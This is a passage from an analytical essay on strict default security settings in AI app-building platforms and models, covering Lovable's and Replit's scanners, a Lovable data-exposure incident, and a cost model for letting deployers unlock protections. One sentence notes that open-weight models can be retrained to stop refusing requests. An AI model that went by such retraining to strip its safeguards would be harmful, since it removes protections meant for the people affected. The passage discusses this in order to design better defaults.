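Strict defaults also create extra work for capable deployers that don't need the protection, since someone has to study the setting and replace it with something better. This burden can be small. Only about 1% of Microsoft's first customers with security defaults opted out. When Microsoft imposed minimum security on its consumer accounts, such as Hotmail and Xbox, account retention rose by more than 10% between 2014 and 2019. Other changes may have contributed, but the strict settings at least didn't drive people away.

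False reassurance is a harder problem. In April 2025, Lovable added a security scanner that checked whether an app had any access rule, but not whether the rule worked. Palmer said this gave users "a false sense of security". According to Lovable (2026), the newer scan runs automatically whenever someone publishes an app and takes 10 to 15 seconds. It doesn't check the app's own code for flaws, which requires a separate scan of two to four minutes. An administrator has to switch on the option that blocks unsafe apps. When Replit's scan launched, users could switch it off before publishing (Replit, 2025).

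Better defaults haven't eliminated wrong or incomplete access rules. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* reports that these are still the most common flaw in AI-built apps, partly because developers override or misapply rules that were on by default. Pluto sells security services, so it has an interest in finding problems. A default can ensure that a rule exists, but it can't determine which of a clinic's staff should see which patients.

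Relying on the developer also means that its mistakes affect every deployer at once. In February 2026, a Lovable update accidentally reopened the source code and conversations of public projects to any user who had the link. An outside researcher reported it on 22 February, but the contractor handling such reports closed this one and others because Lovable had given it outdated instructions. Lovable fixed the fault on 20 April, 57 days after the report. It has since abolished public projects. On its cheaper plans, though, every member of a customer's workspace can still open a project, because limiting access to invited people requires a Business or Enterprise plan, according to Lovable's documentation.

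Default settings have less effect on open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't add logs or spending limits to a copy running on someone else's computer. Strict defaults therefore do little to stop a determined attacker, but they still matter for a town that uses the model through a vendor, because the town won't retrain anything. In that case, the vendor controls most of the layers, so a rule about defaults would have to apply to the vendor as well as the developer.

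### One strict setting or protections that unlock

A developer could apply the same strict setting to every deployer, or let deployers turn it off by showing that they can manage without it. Suppose the setting prevents $15,000 of expected harm a year at each of 900 small deployers and blocks work worth $5,000 to each. At 100 large deployers with their own safeguards, it prevents no harm and blocks work worth $50,000 to each. Applying it to everyone gains $9 million at the small deployers and loses $5 million at the large ones, a net gain of $4 million. If each large deployer can turn it off by spending $10,000 on proof, the loss falls to $1 million and the net gain doubles to $8 million.

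The extra $4 million depends on the test admitting only safe deployers. If an accident at a large deployer costs $50 million, one extra accident about every 12 years would cancel out that gain.

A test of whether an organisation can manage an AI system should establish who can halt the system, how staff can reach that person and when the organisation last overturned one of the system's decisions. A test based on staff, money and legal advice would be easy to run, but Australia's Department of Human Services would have passed it while running Robodebt, its automated debt-recovery scheme. A pass should also expire, so that an agency that has lost a third of its staff has to apply again.

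Small organisations can struggle to get access to the strongest defensive tools, because proving competence takes time and paperwork. A utility with one excellent operator might be competent enough to pass but never apply. A state IT office or an association of utilities could apply for several utilities and supervise how they use the access. Without such an arrangement, the tools would go mainly to organisations that already have good defences.

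Some protections should probably stay on for every deployer. Few deployers have a good reason to keep a factory password or to let an experimental agent delete live records, so a uniform rule against these would have almost no downside. Letting deployers turn a protection off makes more sense when the action it blocks is useful in one organisation and dangerous in another, such as probing a network for weaknesses.
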